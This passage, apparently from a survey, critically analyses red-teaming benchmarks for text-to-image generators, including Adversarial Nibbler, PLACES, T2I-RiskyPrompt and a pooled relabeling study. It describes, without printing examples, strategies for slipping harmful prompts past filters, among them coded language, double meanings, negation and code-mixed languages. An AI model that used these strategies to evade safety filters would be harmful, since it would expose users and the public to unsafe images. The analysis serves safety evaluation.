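The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if the concept still appears and 1 if it doesn't. A method scores high only if it removes the concept and leaves the rest of the picture mostly unchanged.

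The average score over the 11 methods was 0.60 for celebrities, 0.58 for copyrighted content, 0.45 for objects and only 0.29 for artistic styles. When a prompt named the style, every method scored above 0.92 on a related measure that compares captions of the images. In one case, the researchers erased Van Gogh's style with a method called SPM, but the model still produced a painting in his style when they asked for a starry night.

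Fuchi and Takagi conclude that most of the methods are vulnerable to rephrasing. The example supports this, but the low average for styles may exaggerate the problem. Removing a style changes the look of the entire picture, so even erasing it perfectly would probably lower the similarity between the two images more than removing a golf ball would. A high score can also be misleading. The best result on styles, 0.578, came from SDD, which damaged the generator so badly that it scored 0 for the quality of unrelated images.

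Indirect prompts have since become more common in tests of concept erasure. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that early evaluations often relied on a few direct prompts, while newer ones increasingly report how well a method withstands paraphrases.

### What the trained raters did not see

Adversarial Nibbler's volunteers and trained raters answered the same questions about each submission. The table shows how many submissions the volunteers assigned to each type of harm. It also shows how many of the 1,518 pairs were assigned to that type by at least one of the five raters, and how many by at least three. A pair could be assigned to several types.

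| Type of harm | Volunteers | At least one rater | At least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic images | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 38 |

For sexual images the totals are close, but the raters hardly ever agreed that an image showed a stereotype. The collection has 150 images of stereotypes if one rater's opinion is enough, but only three if a majority has to agree. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people judge stereotypes according to their own background and experience. With majority labels, Adversarial Nibbler mainly tests for nudity and, to a lesser extent, violence, although more than a quarter of its submissions were about bias.

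Volunteers and trained raters also disagreed about which tricks the prompts used. Volunteers reported combining harmless parts in 164 submissions, but a majority of raters recognized this in only one. A majority of raters saw coded language in 336 submissions, while volunteers reported it in only 147. The raters evidently suspected hidden meanings where the volunteers had reported none.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the questionnaire. Volunteers said that an image targeted people's body type in 86 submissions, while at least three raters said so in 1,351, which is more than the number of images that a majority of raters considered unsafe. The raters probably marked whatever characteristics were visible in the picture, whether or not it attacked anyone for them. Quaye and colleagues instead take the wide gaps between volunteers' and raters' answers to this question as a sign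 that safety is relative.

### Is the prompt itself safe?

The raters found prompts harder to judge than images. The organizers mixed in test items with expected answers, and raters gave those answers on average 92% of the time for images and 82% for prompts. The organizers took the lower figure as a sign that judging text is more subjective.

The order of the questions may also have influenced the answers. The raters assessed the image first, and it was still on the page when they assessed the prompt. Someone who has just seen a disturbing picture can easily read a sinister meaning into the prompt that produced it. By contrast, the annotators who relabeled I2P for JailbreakDiffBench judged the text alone, and found many of its prompts harmless. The ratings in Adversarial Nibbler are therefore weak evidence of how a prompt would look to someone who hasn't seen the image.

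Quaye and colleagues compared the raters' majority verdicts on the prompts with three automatic systems. A set of Google's internal classifiers flagged 23% of the prompts and agreed with the raters on 59%; Perspective, a toxicity scorer, flagged 0.3% and agreed on 52%; and a public classifier trained on Reddit posts flagged 54% and agreed on 56%. Labeling every prompt safe would have matched the raters on 52%. On images, the internal classifiers agreed with the raters 86% of the time.

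Among prompts that the raters considered unsafe, the internal classifiers caught only 9% of those in which at least two raters saw coded language, compared with 55% of those in which raters saw sensitive terms, such as words for a religion or an ethnic group. The paper attributes the misses on coded language to humans recognizing unsafe intent from context that the classifiers miss. This is plausible, but the raters had also seen the picture, and the text classifiers had not.

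### Asking 637 other people

If people differ in what they see as a stereotype, raters from other backgrounds should notice some that the trained raters missed. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose View of Safety?* with 1,000 pairs from Adversarial Nibbler. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of roughly equal size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. At least 20 people, and sometimes 30 or more, rated each pair on a five-point scale, separately for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

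*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the study, reports that 25% of the images were rated safe by most of the trained raters but unsafe by the larger group. The gap was widest for bias. The 25% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole collection, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs on which the original raters were split. Nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so it's unclear whether background or training explains the gap.

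The new raters often disagreed with one another. Their reliability score was 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Black raters tended to give higher harm scores than White raters, and women higher scores than men, but the differences were modest. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

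Giving each group its own correct label would preserve some real differences, but most of the disagreement would remain. The researchers also divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. For the broad groups, this ratio ranged from 0.97 to 1.12, so people agreed with members of their own group hardly more than with outsiders. The highest ratio for any combination of two characteristics was nearly 1.4, for young Black raters.

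A single correct label is therefore a reasonable simplification for most sexual images, but not for stereotypes. For stereotypes, the share of raters who object is more informative than the majority label, if the benchmark also states who the raters were.

### Few volunteers, mostly from North America and Europe

One objection to the contest is that its volunteers were few and unrepresentative. Website statistics suggest that about 57% of first-round participants were from North America and 13% from Europe, with almost none from Africa. The organizers had promoted the contest mainly to academics, offering a leaderboard and a chance to publish, and had held events at American universities.

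The organizers responded by recruiting in sub-Saharan Africa. According to Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 83 of the 111 participants in the second round, which ended in January 2024, came from 14 countries in the region. The round added about 3,000 examples, but only about 3% of the prompts used African languages.

The largest response is PLACES, the project with the temple example. Rastogi and colleagues worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, and used the contest's interface to collect 26,139 pairs from more than 500 submitters. They compared the new prompts with 2,396 from Adversarial Nibbler and found that a large part of the older set was unlike anything in PLACES. Most of that part came from a single submitter, so an open contest can evidently reflect one enthusiast's interests.

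PLACES has its own biases, because its participants were students who received money or other rewards and whom the researchers regularly showed examples of good and bad submissions. Its idea of harm is also much broader. One participant objected to a picture of an Indian child shaking hands with an elder instead of touching the elder's feet, and others objected that generators drew local dishes as burgers. These are real failures, but few services would prohibit the images, and including them in an unsafe rate would change what the rate measures.

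Many PLACES prompts mix English with a local language, and Rastogi and colleagues argue that this helps the prompts get past filters. When they translated such prompts fully into English, Perspective flagged 5.3% that it had passed in the original and passed 5.0% that it had flagged. The mixture made the filter less consistent, but there is little sign that it made the filter more lenient overall.

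One example is enough to show that a generator can fail, whoever wrote it. The objection matters more when the collection is used to estimate a failure rate, which depends heavily on who wrote the prompts. Quaye and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the dataset isn't sufficient as a safety benchmark on its own and shouldn't serve as a standard for comparing models. They advise developers to have people check at least some of the images.

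### From 1,000 prompts to 27,650

Volunteers are also slow, so *From Seed to Harvest* uses language models to write variants of their prompts. The researchers chose 1,000 prompts from four rounds of the contest, 250 for each of four types of harm. They identified seven strategies in the volunteers' notes: visual similarity, coded language, double meanings, negation, vagueness, changes of place, and changes of demographic group. Four language models each wrote five variants of every prompt for every strategy. From each batch of 20, the researchers kept the four that differed most. This would have produced 28,000 prompts, but the models sometimes refused, and the final number was 27,650.

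The new prompts mention 535 places, compared with 58 in the volunteers' prompts. Shannon entropy, which also reflects how evenly the mentions are spread, rose from 5.28 to 7.48, equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 179. But the new set has nearly 28 times as many prompts, and one of the seven strategies told the models to swap place names, so the increase shows mainly that the models followed instructions. The researchers warn that some of these prompts may rely on stereotypes or oversimplify other cultures.

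The researchers tested the new prompts by making one image from each with five older generators and scoring the images with three classifiers. They also tested prompts that the models had written from a volunteer's prompt alone or from a strategy alone. The table gives the share of images each classifier flagged.

| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion's image filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' own | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
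| Written from a volunteer's prompt | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Written from a strategy | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Written from both | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

Two classifiers flagged fewer images from the expanded set than from the volunteers' prompts, and one flagged more than twice as many, although *From Seed to Harvest* describes the results as comparable. The comparison is also uneven, because the volunteers had picked out their images as harmful, while the new images were unselected. NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's filter both look mainly for sexual content, yet they rank the four sets in almost opposite orders. The study had no human raters to resolve these disagreements, and the researchers withheld the new prompts to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check which ones produce harmful images.

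## T2I-RiskyPrompt: prompts kept because they work

Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt because they thought older collections covered too few harms, had imprecise labels and contained too many prompts that seldom lead to an unsafe image. To fix the last problem, they generated images from each candidate prompt and kept only the prompts that produced the intended kind of unsafe image, a step called validity filtering.

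### From 12,251 prompts to 6,432

Zhang and colleagues based their types of harm on the usage policies of DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Microsoft, Meta and Google. The six categories are pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. They divide these into 14 subcategories, some of which are broad. For example, any picture of a political leader counts as politically sensitive.

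The researchers then worked in six stages:

1. They collected 12,251 prompts. Those on sex, violence and disturbing content came from older collections. For copyright, GPT-4o wrote about five prompts for each of 203 Disney and Pokémon characters and 200 company logos. For crimes, it listed typical visual elements and combined them at random.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt as a detailed scene of at most 70 tokens (words or parts of words), with instructions to emphasize the category of harm. It refused to rewrite pornographic prompts, so the researchers trained a Llama 3 model on the other rewrites and used that instead.
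3. They removed near duplicates, defined as prompts with a CLIP similarity above 0.8 to another prompt.
4. GPT-4o assigned the prompts to subcategories, and people checked its labels. About a sixth of the final prompts have more than one label.
5. They made two images per prompt with each of two generators, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 Dev. People examined the images, and the researchers dropped the prompts whose images lacked the intended risky element.
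6. For each remaining prompt, people wrote down what made its images risky, such as a masked person holding a weapon in a shop.

At the end, 6,432 prompts remained, or 52.5% of those collected.

The paper doesn't specify how many of a prompt's four images had to be risky for the prompt to be kept. The 6,432 prompts produced 25,728 images, and the researchers report that 20,792 of them (about 81%) were risky, so they evidently didn't require all four. If one was enough, a prompt that produces a risky image only 20% of the time would still have a 59% chance of being kept, though the high average suggests that such prompts are a minority.

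### Perplexity and effectiveness

Zhang and colleagues compare their collection with five older ones on two measures. Perplexity shows how well a language model can predict a text. For a prompt with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 86 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 86 equally likely ones.

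Prompt effectiveness is the share of generated images that are unsafe. To measure it, the researchers made one image per prompt with each of eight generators, then used a pornography detector and Q16 to identify the unsafe images. The comparison covers only pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities, because all six collections include these categories.

| Collection | Prompts tested for effectiveness | Perplexity | Effectiveness, eight generators | Effectiveness, SD 1.4 | Effectiveness, SD3 |
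|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 3,270 | 2,587 | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.321 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 434 | 2,511 | 0.455 | 0.447 | 0.422 |
| T2ISafety | 424 | 2,613 | 0.512 | 0.538 | 0.488 |
| T2VSafetyBench | 1,961 | 3,143 | 0.525 | 0.520 | 0.512 |
| SafeSora | 2,785 | 1,891 | 0.551 | 0.589 | 0.564 |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 3,484 | 86 | 0.741 | 0.690 | 0.785 |

The 434 Unsafe Diffusion prompts are evidently the ones from Lexica and the templates, without the 500 from 4chan. Two of the collections come from research on video generators. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines 2,325 prompts from real users, 1,230 written by GPT-4, and about 845 from search programs such as Ring-A-Bell. According to *SafeSora* (2024), real users wrote about 45% of its 14,711 prompts and the researchers wrote the rest. Miao and colleagues reviewed their prompts by hand, and people labeled SafeSora's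 videos together with the prompts, so Zhang and colleagues are too harsh when they write that such collections rely solely on automatic labels.

Perplexity measures how predictable a prompt's wording is, but Zhang and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of clear meaning. A gallery prompt that lists a subject, three artists and six style terms may be clear about what to draw and still have high perplexity. Text that GPT-4o has just rewritten is bound to score lower. The researchers also don't name the language model they used to calculate perplexity. Among the five older collections, perplexity has almost no relation to effectiveness. For example, T2VSafetyBench has the highest perplexity and the second-highest effectiveness.

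The advantage in effectiveness is more convincing. Even without SD3 and FLUX, which could inflate its score because they were used to select the prompts, T2I-RiskyPrompt averages 0.730, compared with 0.565 for SafeSora, the best of the older collections. T2I-RiskyPrompt is therefore the better choice for a tester who wants many unsafe images from few prompts. Those images won't necessarily be more severe, though. *InGuard* (2026) points out that collections of this kind record how often a prompt elicits a risk but not how severe the risk is.

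### The generators that choose the prompts

Zhang and colleagues' main test counts a prompt as risky if either of the two images generated from it is risky. SD3 had the highest average over the 14 subcategories (0.923), followed by HiDream (0.903). Stable Diffusion 1.4 (0.790) and PixArt (0.774) had the lowest. From these scores, the researchers concluded that risk tends to rise with capability.

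SD3 had also helped to select the prompts, and this alone can raise a generator's score. Suppose two equally unsafe generators, A and B, each produce an unsafe image from 50 of 100 candidate prompts, and 30 of these prompts work on both. If the researchers keep only the 50 prompts that work on A, A has an unsafe rate of 100%, while B has 60%, because only 30 of the 50 work on it. Filtering with B would reverse the result.

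In general, if $F$ is the generator used for filtering and $M$ the one under test, the share of kept prompts that work on $M$ is

$$R_M = \frac{P(\text{prompt works on both } M \text{ and } F)}{P(\text{prompt works on } F)}.$$

This equals 1 when $M$ and $F$ are the same generator. Otherwise, it depends on how much the failures of $M$ overlap with those of $F$, so a generator that resembles $F$ will look riskier than one that doesn't.

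*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides good evidence of this effect in language models. The researchers took four language tests and, for each of 18 models, removed the questions that were easy for that model. The model used for filtering usually fell several places in the ranking on the remaining questions, and it never rose. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues advise against using the same model to filter a test and to measure its difficulty.

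Zhang and colleagues didn't test how far this applies to T2I-RiskyPrompt, so it can only be inferred. A prompt could qualify on either SD3 or FLUX, so neither generator was certain to score 100%. But the filter and the main test used the same two seeds. If the other settings were also the same, SD3 and FLUX produced the same pictures again, and their scores largely repeat the filter's results.

The judge may add to this. In the main test, a small multimodal model checked each image for the risky elements that people had described from SD3's and FLUX's pictures in the last stage of construction. If another generator depicts a theft differently, the judge could miss it.

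The filter could also produce part of the link between capability and risk. It uses SD3 and FLUX, which are both more capable than the oldest generators in the test. It therefore keeps prompts that only a capable generator can draw, such as those that need legible lettering, and drops prompts that produce unsafe images only on an older generator. For example, Wu and colleagues' artist-name prompts often produced nudes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but harmless pictures on SDXL. If SD3 and FLUX also drew harmless pictures from them, the filter would remove prompts on which the older generator was more dangerous.

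The effectiveness figures allow a rough check because they cover the same eight generators and the same two classifiers on all six collections. Zhang and colleagues list the generators in order of capability. On the older collections, this order has no clear link to the share of unsafe images, with rank correlations from −0.33 for I2P to 0.26 for T2ISafety. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, the correlation is 0.79. Eight generators are too few for precise correlations, but the difference is large, and it can only come from the prompts.

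The filter is not necessarily the cause. The next table compares each generator's effectiveness score on T2I-RiskyPrompt with its average score on the five older collections.

| Generator | Used as a filter | Average, older collections | T2I-RiskyPrompt | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | yes | 0.389 | 0.758 | 0.37 |
| HiDream | no | 0.419 | 0.765 | 0.35 |
| CogView4 | no | 0.423 | 0.766 | 0.34 |
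| SD3 | yes | 0.461 | 0.785 | 0.32 |
| SDXL | no | 0.391 | 0.608 | 0.22 |
| SD 1.4 | no | 0.486 | 0.690 | 0.20 |
| PixArt | no | 0.514 | 0.699 | 0.19 |
| Janus Pro | no | 0.698 | 0.853 | 0.15 |

CogView4 and HiDream were not used in the filtering, but their scores rose about as much as those of SD3 and FLUX, which were. Any advantage specific to the two filtering generators must therefore be small, at least on this measure. Something about the prompts makes a group of newer diffusion models look riskier. The filter could still be the cause if these models produce unsafe images from much the same prompts as SD3 and FLUX. The rewriting is an equally good explanation, because long, detailed prompts raise the scores of generators that can follow them. Running the rewritten prompts without the filter would help separate the two causes.

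Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a link between capability and harm in *FVH-Bench*, which didn't filter prompts by whether they produced harmful images. Its 669 prompts ask for pictures that are harmful because of how people could use them, such as forged records or instructions for something dangerous. At least four of five reviewers had to approve each prompt's purpose, labels and clarity. Across 11 recent generators, those that followed the prompts more closely also tended to score higher for harm, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

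This makes it unlikely that filtering creates the whole link, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhu and colleagues measured capability and harm on the same pictures, and a picture that closely follows a harmful request will almost inevitably score high for harm. Language-model agents also wrote their prompts, in the same clear and detailed style that may favor capable generators in T2I-RiskyPrompt. Still, better generators probably do produce more harm when someone asks for it plainly. Miao and colleagues had reached a similar view about video generators, some of which seemed safer only because they couldn't interpret the subtler harms. T2I-RiskyPrompt's figures may still exaggerate the effect, and they provide little evidence about vaguer requests.

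Validity filtering causes fewer problems when researchers compare safety methods on a single generator. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied a stricter filter to prompts from I2P, MMA-Diffusion, Unsafe Diffusion and a fourth collection, keeping a prompt only if at least four of its five images were unsafe. This left 991 of 6,326 prompts for general harm and 1,539 of 4,518 for nudity. The paper then tested nine concept-removal methods on both the full and the filtered lists. The results correlated at 0.977 for harm and 0.984 for nudity, so the shorter lists gave nearly the same comparison with much less computing. Individual results could still change a lot, and one method's nudity figure went from 38.8% to 58.4%.

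Ren and colleagues also give a good reason for filtering. Prompts that name a celebrity nearly always produce the celebrity, while many nudity prompts rarely produce nudity. A developer who compares the two raw rates may conclude that celebrities are the bigger problem and neglect nudity, even though the difference in rates comes from the prompts.

### What the rewriting removes

If the pupil's request for a film detective went through the rewriting stage under the category "smoking", GPT-4o would have to emphasize smoking and add details. Its version would very probably mention a cigarette, which would make an implicit request explicit. GPT-4o would probably also replace the slang word "durry" with "cigarette", so that prompt would no longer test whether a filter knows the slang.

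The finished prompts are very explicit. Zhang and colleagues' word list, which combines frequent risky words with the names of politicians, logos and cartoon characters, detects 92.9% of them. For bloody content and for drug crimes, a single word detects about 90%. The list comes from the same prompts, so these rates don't prove that it would work on other prompts, but they do show how openly these ones name risky content.

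The most frequent keywords for political satire include "political metaphor" and "political sensitivity", which are names from the taxonomy. GPT-4o may have copied them into the prompts while emphasizing the category, or introduced them when it extracted the keywords, since it was also given the category then.

Rewriting could also make a harmless prompt harmful, especially one from I2P, where the label may not fit the text. If GPT-4o received the prompt about the sad prisoner with his tablet computer under the label "self-harm", it would have to add self-harm that wasn't in the original. The result might be a good test prompt, but it would no longer be what a gallery user had asked for.

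In return, the prompts have a uniform style, so if a generator does worse on drug crimes than on logos, the cause is less likely to be a difference in how the prompts are written, such as garbled forum posts in one category and neat captions in the other.

### Do unclear prompts measure chance?

Zhang and colleagues' more fundamental argument for the rewriting is that the older prompts produce risky images mainly because the prompts are ambiguous and generators are random, so these prompts are unreliable for measuring safety. If a vague prompt produces a bloody picture with one seed and a landscape with the next, the bloody picture is little evidence of how the generator handles requests for blood. The result of a clear request is easier to interpret, because an unsafe picture shows that the generator complied, while a safe one shows that it either avoided the unsafe content or couldn't produce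 it.

This argument is strong for single prompts but weak for averages, because random variation shrinks as the number of prompts grows. With 3,270 I2P prompts and one image each, an unsafe rate of 32% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. SD3 scored 32.1% on these prompts and HiDream 22.4%, a gap far too wide for chance to explain. The two generators therefore differ in what they add to an unclear request, or at least in what the classifiers flag in their images.

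Vague prompts can also expose consistent faults in a generator. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) agrees that I2P's prompts are unlikely to produce harmful images and relies mainly on Six-CD's more effective ones. But it also uses 50 prompts that consist of only a country's name and one neutral noun, because Stable Diffusion produces harmful images more often for some countries than for others. Prompts rewritten to spell out the harm could not reveal this difference, which matters to users who never asked for anything unsafe.

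T2I-RiskyPrompt, with its clear prompts, is therefore better suited to testing whether a generator will carry out a harmful request, while I2P's vague prompts are more useful for seeing what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

Wukong-Demons handles chance differently, by recording a label and seed for each image and keeping the prompts that failed. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, also object to labels based on text alone, since the outcome can change with the seed. They used SDXL to make ten images from each of 7,640 machine-written prompts, spread over the same seven categories as I2P. GPT-4o mini assigned the labels, a moderation model checked them, and people verified about a tenth of the images, mostly those on which the two models had disagreed.

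| Collection | Unsafe images | Prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Wukong-Demons | 54.3% | 90.3% |
| I2P | 32.3% | 82.8% |
| CoPro | 21.4% | 56.1% |

The figures for I2P show that one unsafe image is weak evidence that a prompt works reliably. A filter that required at least one unsafe image in ten would keep 83% of its prompts, even though two thirds of their images are safe. With labels for every image, researchers can choose a stricter threshold or study the prompts whose results vary.

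The drawback is that the labels apply only to SDXL. Another generator will produce a different image from the same prompt and seed, so anyone testing it has to generate and judge all the images again.

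## Which harms and languages the public collections cover

Each collection sorts its prompts under its own headings, so their coverage is hard to compare. A prompt that one collection files under "shocking" might count as "violence" or "disturbing" in another. To address this, Bavalatti and colleagues pooled eight public collections, 119,561 prompts in total, and relabeled every prompt under one scheme. The eight are I2P, CoPro, MMA-Diffusion, Adversarial Nibbler, SafeGen's captions, P4D, SneakyPrompt and ART. ART, which trains language models to find harmless-looking prompts with unsafe results, supplied 6,571 of the prompts. Unsafe Diffusion is not in the pool, nor is T2I-RiskyPrompt, which came out later.

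### One set of labels for eight collections

Bavalatti and colleagues based their categories on AIR 2024, a taxonomy of AI risks drawn from government regulations and company policies. The taxonomy groups 314 risks into 45 categories, which belong to 16 broader ones. Bavalatti and colleagues used the 16 broad categories and added two classes, "benign" and "harmful, other", the second for prompts that seem harmful but fit nowhere else.

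GPT-4o mini assigned each prompt to one of the 18 classes, given definitions and three examples of each class. A second query then assigned a subcategory within that class, so any mistake in the first step carried over to the second.

To check the labels, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts in proportion to the size of each class. This left too few from the rare classes, so they added more until every class had at least 30, for a total of 1,316. A person then decided whether the model's label fitted its definition. If $s$ of the $n$ labels checked in a class were correct, the estimated accuracy is

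$$\hat{a} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The formula pulls small samples slightly toward one half. The 0.39 for fundamental rights, for example, comes from 12 correct labels out of 31. The table shows ten of the 18 classes.

| Label | Prompts checked | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 491 | 0.96 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Criminal activities | 30 | 0.91 | 0.79–0.98 |
| Benign | 258 | 0.89 | 0.85–0.92 |
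| Violence and extremism | 33 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.89 |
| Hate and toxicity | 77 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Self-harm | 30 | 0.62 | 0.45–0.78 |
| Discrimination and bias | 30 | 0.62 | 0.45–0.78 |
| Harmful, other | 66 | 0.49 | 0.37–0.60 |
| Operational misuses | 30 | 0.41 | 0.25–0.58 |
| Fundamental rights | 31 | 0.39 | 0.24–0.56 |

Weighted by class size, about 86% of labels are correct. That is accurate enough to describe the pool as a whole, but not the rare harms. About 11% of the "benign" labels are wrong, which would be some 3,300 prompts. The violence class has only 3,790, so the prompts mislabeled as benign could easily include a good part of those that belong in a small class.

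Some of the low scores arise because each prompt gets only one label. Bavalatti and colleagues found that prompts labeled "fundamental rights" usually belonged in several categories, and they counted the single label as wrong. They recommend allowing several labels per prompt in future work. On the other hand, the checkers saw the model's label before they judged it, and people often accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

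The new labels also differ widely from the collections' original labels. Most prompts originally labeled as discrimination or bias became "sexual content", and many labeled as criminal activity became "economic harm". The two sets matched reasonably well only for sexual content, self-harm and hate.

### Half the pool is sexual, mainly because of one collection

About 49% of the prompts in the pool are sexual, and 25.6% are benign. No other category exceeds 7.72%. Hate is evidently the next largest harmful category, while "harmful, other" accounts for 6.56% and violence for about 3%. The remaining 13 categories together make up roughly 8%. Manipulation has 91 prompts, and the subcategory for the use and development of weapons has 67. Bavalatti and colleagues also list misinformation, fraud, dehumanization and eating disorders as badly underrepresented.

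They conclude that open collections focus mainly on sexual content. This is true of the pool, but SafeGen's 55,993 captions of explicit photographs make up almost half of it. Fewer than 10% of these captions are benign. If nearly all the rest were labeled "sexual content", as one would expect, SafeGen supplies about nine tenths of the pool's sexual prompts, and only about a tenth of the prompts in the other seven collections are sexual.

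The collections differ greatly in how evenly they cover harms. SafeGen, MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt are the least balanced, while P4D, CoPro and ART are the most balanced. The balanced collections include prompts for testing violence or self-harm, though not many. Researchers focus on sexual content more than the collections require. Most papers on concept erasure use I2P only to test for nudity, even though it covers other harms.

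Some thinly covered categories don't need more prompts. AIR 2024 covers AI systems in general, and some of its categories, such as operational misuses and security risks, are mostly about what people do with software. A picture can rarely cause these harms by itself. Coverage of misinformation and fraud matters more, because a convincing forged document or fake news photograph can do serious damage. Newer collections have begun to cover these areas. FVH-Bench includes requests for forged records, and T2I-RiskyPrompt has a category for political content.

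### What the "benign" quarter contains

Bavalatti and colleagues label a prompt benign unless a person can readily recognize it as harmful. The benign class therefore includes innocent-looking requests, prompts too garbled to understand, neutral prompts that test whether a generator draws stereotypes, and starting prompts that a collection's creators later turn into harmful ones.

The pupil's request for a film detective would count as benign under this rule, as would most implicit requests. In most of the eight collections, more than 45% of the prompts are benign. For Adversarial Nibbler this is a sign of success, because its organizers asked volunteers for such prompts. In CoPro, some of the benign prompts may be the harmless versions that the language model wrote deliberately, though it isn't clear which of the four versions are in the pool.

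Most of the jumbled prompts from automated search did not end up in the benign class, although the rule should have put them there too. Fewer than 10% of the prompts in MMA-Diffusion are classed as benign. GPT-4o mini evidently detected the request behind the strange wording, much as the prompt filters in Jin and colleagues' tests did. Garbled text therefore probably makes up only a small part of the benign quarter. The themes GPT-4o identified most often in that quarter were artistic expression, character design, humor and surrealism, which suggests that much of it is ordinary gallery text.

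The 25.6% includes both harmless prompts and prompts that produce unsafe images despite their benign wording. Telling them apart requires looking at the generated images, but Bavalatti and colleagues examined only the text. Deleting the benign prompts to clean up the pool would remove most of its implicit requests.

### Almost everything is in English

An automatic language detector classified 113,004 prompts (98.4%) as English. The other 1,837 are in 15 languages, including 267 in French, 204 in Italian, 100 in Hindi, 85 in Spanish, 6 in Russian and 2 in Arabic. None were classified as Chinese. The counts total 114,841, which is 4,720 fewer than the full pool. Removing duplicates could explain the difference, because P4D seems to consist mainly of I2P prompts.

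Swahili is the second most common language, with 636 prompts, more than a third of the non-English total. This is strange because none of the eight collections concentrated on East Africa, where Swahili is spoken. Adversarial Nibbler did recruit in sub-Saharan Africa, but few of the resulting prompts used an African language, and the pool contains only 924 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler.

More likely, the detector labeled nonsense as Swahili. According to its model card, the detector, Hugging Face's *xlm-roberta-base-language-detection*, assigns each text to one of 20 languages. The card lists no option for "unknown" or "not a language". The pool contains plenty of text that is hard to classify, including hundreds of jumbled MMA-Diffusion prompts and the "araffe" captions from SafeGen. Swahili is one of the few choices left for an invented word in the Latin alphabet that doesn't resemble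 any of the European languages on the list.

The detector's good test results don't rule this out. It was right on 99.6% of 10,000 test texts, including all 500 English ones, but a perfect score on 500 texts is compatible with an error rate of 0.6%, or about 690 prompts in a pool of this size. The test texts also came from the same dataset as the training texts, and presumably contained few invented words.

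This is still an inference, which reading the 636 prompts would confirm or refute. If it is right, the share of prompts in languages other than English falls from 1.6% to about 1%. The share could be even lower, because a detector may also misclassify a short English prompt full of Italian painters' names as Italian. The detector would also misclassify any prompt in Hausa, Yoruba or Korean, which are not on its list, but probably as another language rather than English.

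### Unsafe prompts in Chinese

How much an English-only benchmark misses depends on whether the generator understands other languages. Leng and colleagues tested this by translating the 30 prompts of TemplateLong, their set of long, explicit descriptions, into Chinese. They used Google Translate, and bilingual experts corrected the result. Each of the seven generators then made ten images per prompt, as in the English test.

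Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo version scored 0.280 and 0.200 for unsafe images in English, but both scored zero in Chinese. Their images were damaged or unrelated to the request, and Leng and colleagues rightly attribute this apparent safety to the models' linguistic limits. Three of the multimodal models still produced unsafe images in Chinese, with scores of 0.183 for Janus, 0.197 for Janus Pro and 0.243 for VILA-U.

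The zeros come from the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses CLIP's text encoders together with T5, all trained mainly on English. T5's vocabulary covers English and a few other European languages, so most Chinese characters become the same "unknown" symbol. CLIP breaks them into fragments that were rare in its training data. In both cases, the encoder's output contains little of the prompt's meaning, and the generator produces an arbitrary image. Multimodal models, such as Janus and Janus Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, process the prompt with a full language model, which has often been trained on text in several languages.

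The multimodal models' unsafe scores fell considerably in Chinese, although Leng and colleagues write that they remain high. Janus Pro's Chinese score was about a third of its English score of 0.613. Janus and VILA-U scored 0.373 and 0.460 on the English prompts even with an image filter, so their unfiltered English scores were at least that high, and both lost about half or more in Chinese. The models may understand Chinese less well, in which case they look safer than they are for a Chinese speaker whose requests they do understand. A count of damaged images in Chinese would help to show this, but Leng and colleagues counted them only for English.

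The test used only 30 prompts in one language, too few to give a reliable rate for Chinese, but it shows why language coverage matters more now than in 2022. An English-only list missed little when the common generators could hardly process anything else, but it leaves most of the world's languages untested on a multilingual generator. The zero for Stable Diffusion 3.5 applies only to the model on its own. If a company translated prompts into English before passing them to the model, the English scores would be a better guide.

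### A translated prompt keeps the original harm

Translation is the easiest way to make a benchmark multilingual, and for some purposes the best, because when only the language changes, any difference in the results must come from the language. Two recent projects translate benchmarks for models that read images rather than generate them. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) translates 5,040 harmful text-image pairs into 12 languages, producing 60,480 test items. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) also starts from an English set, which covers eight harmful scenarios, and translates both the questions and the text inside the images.

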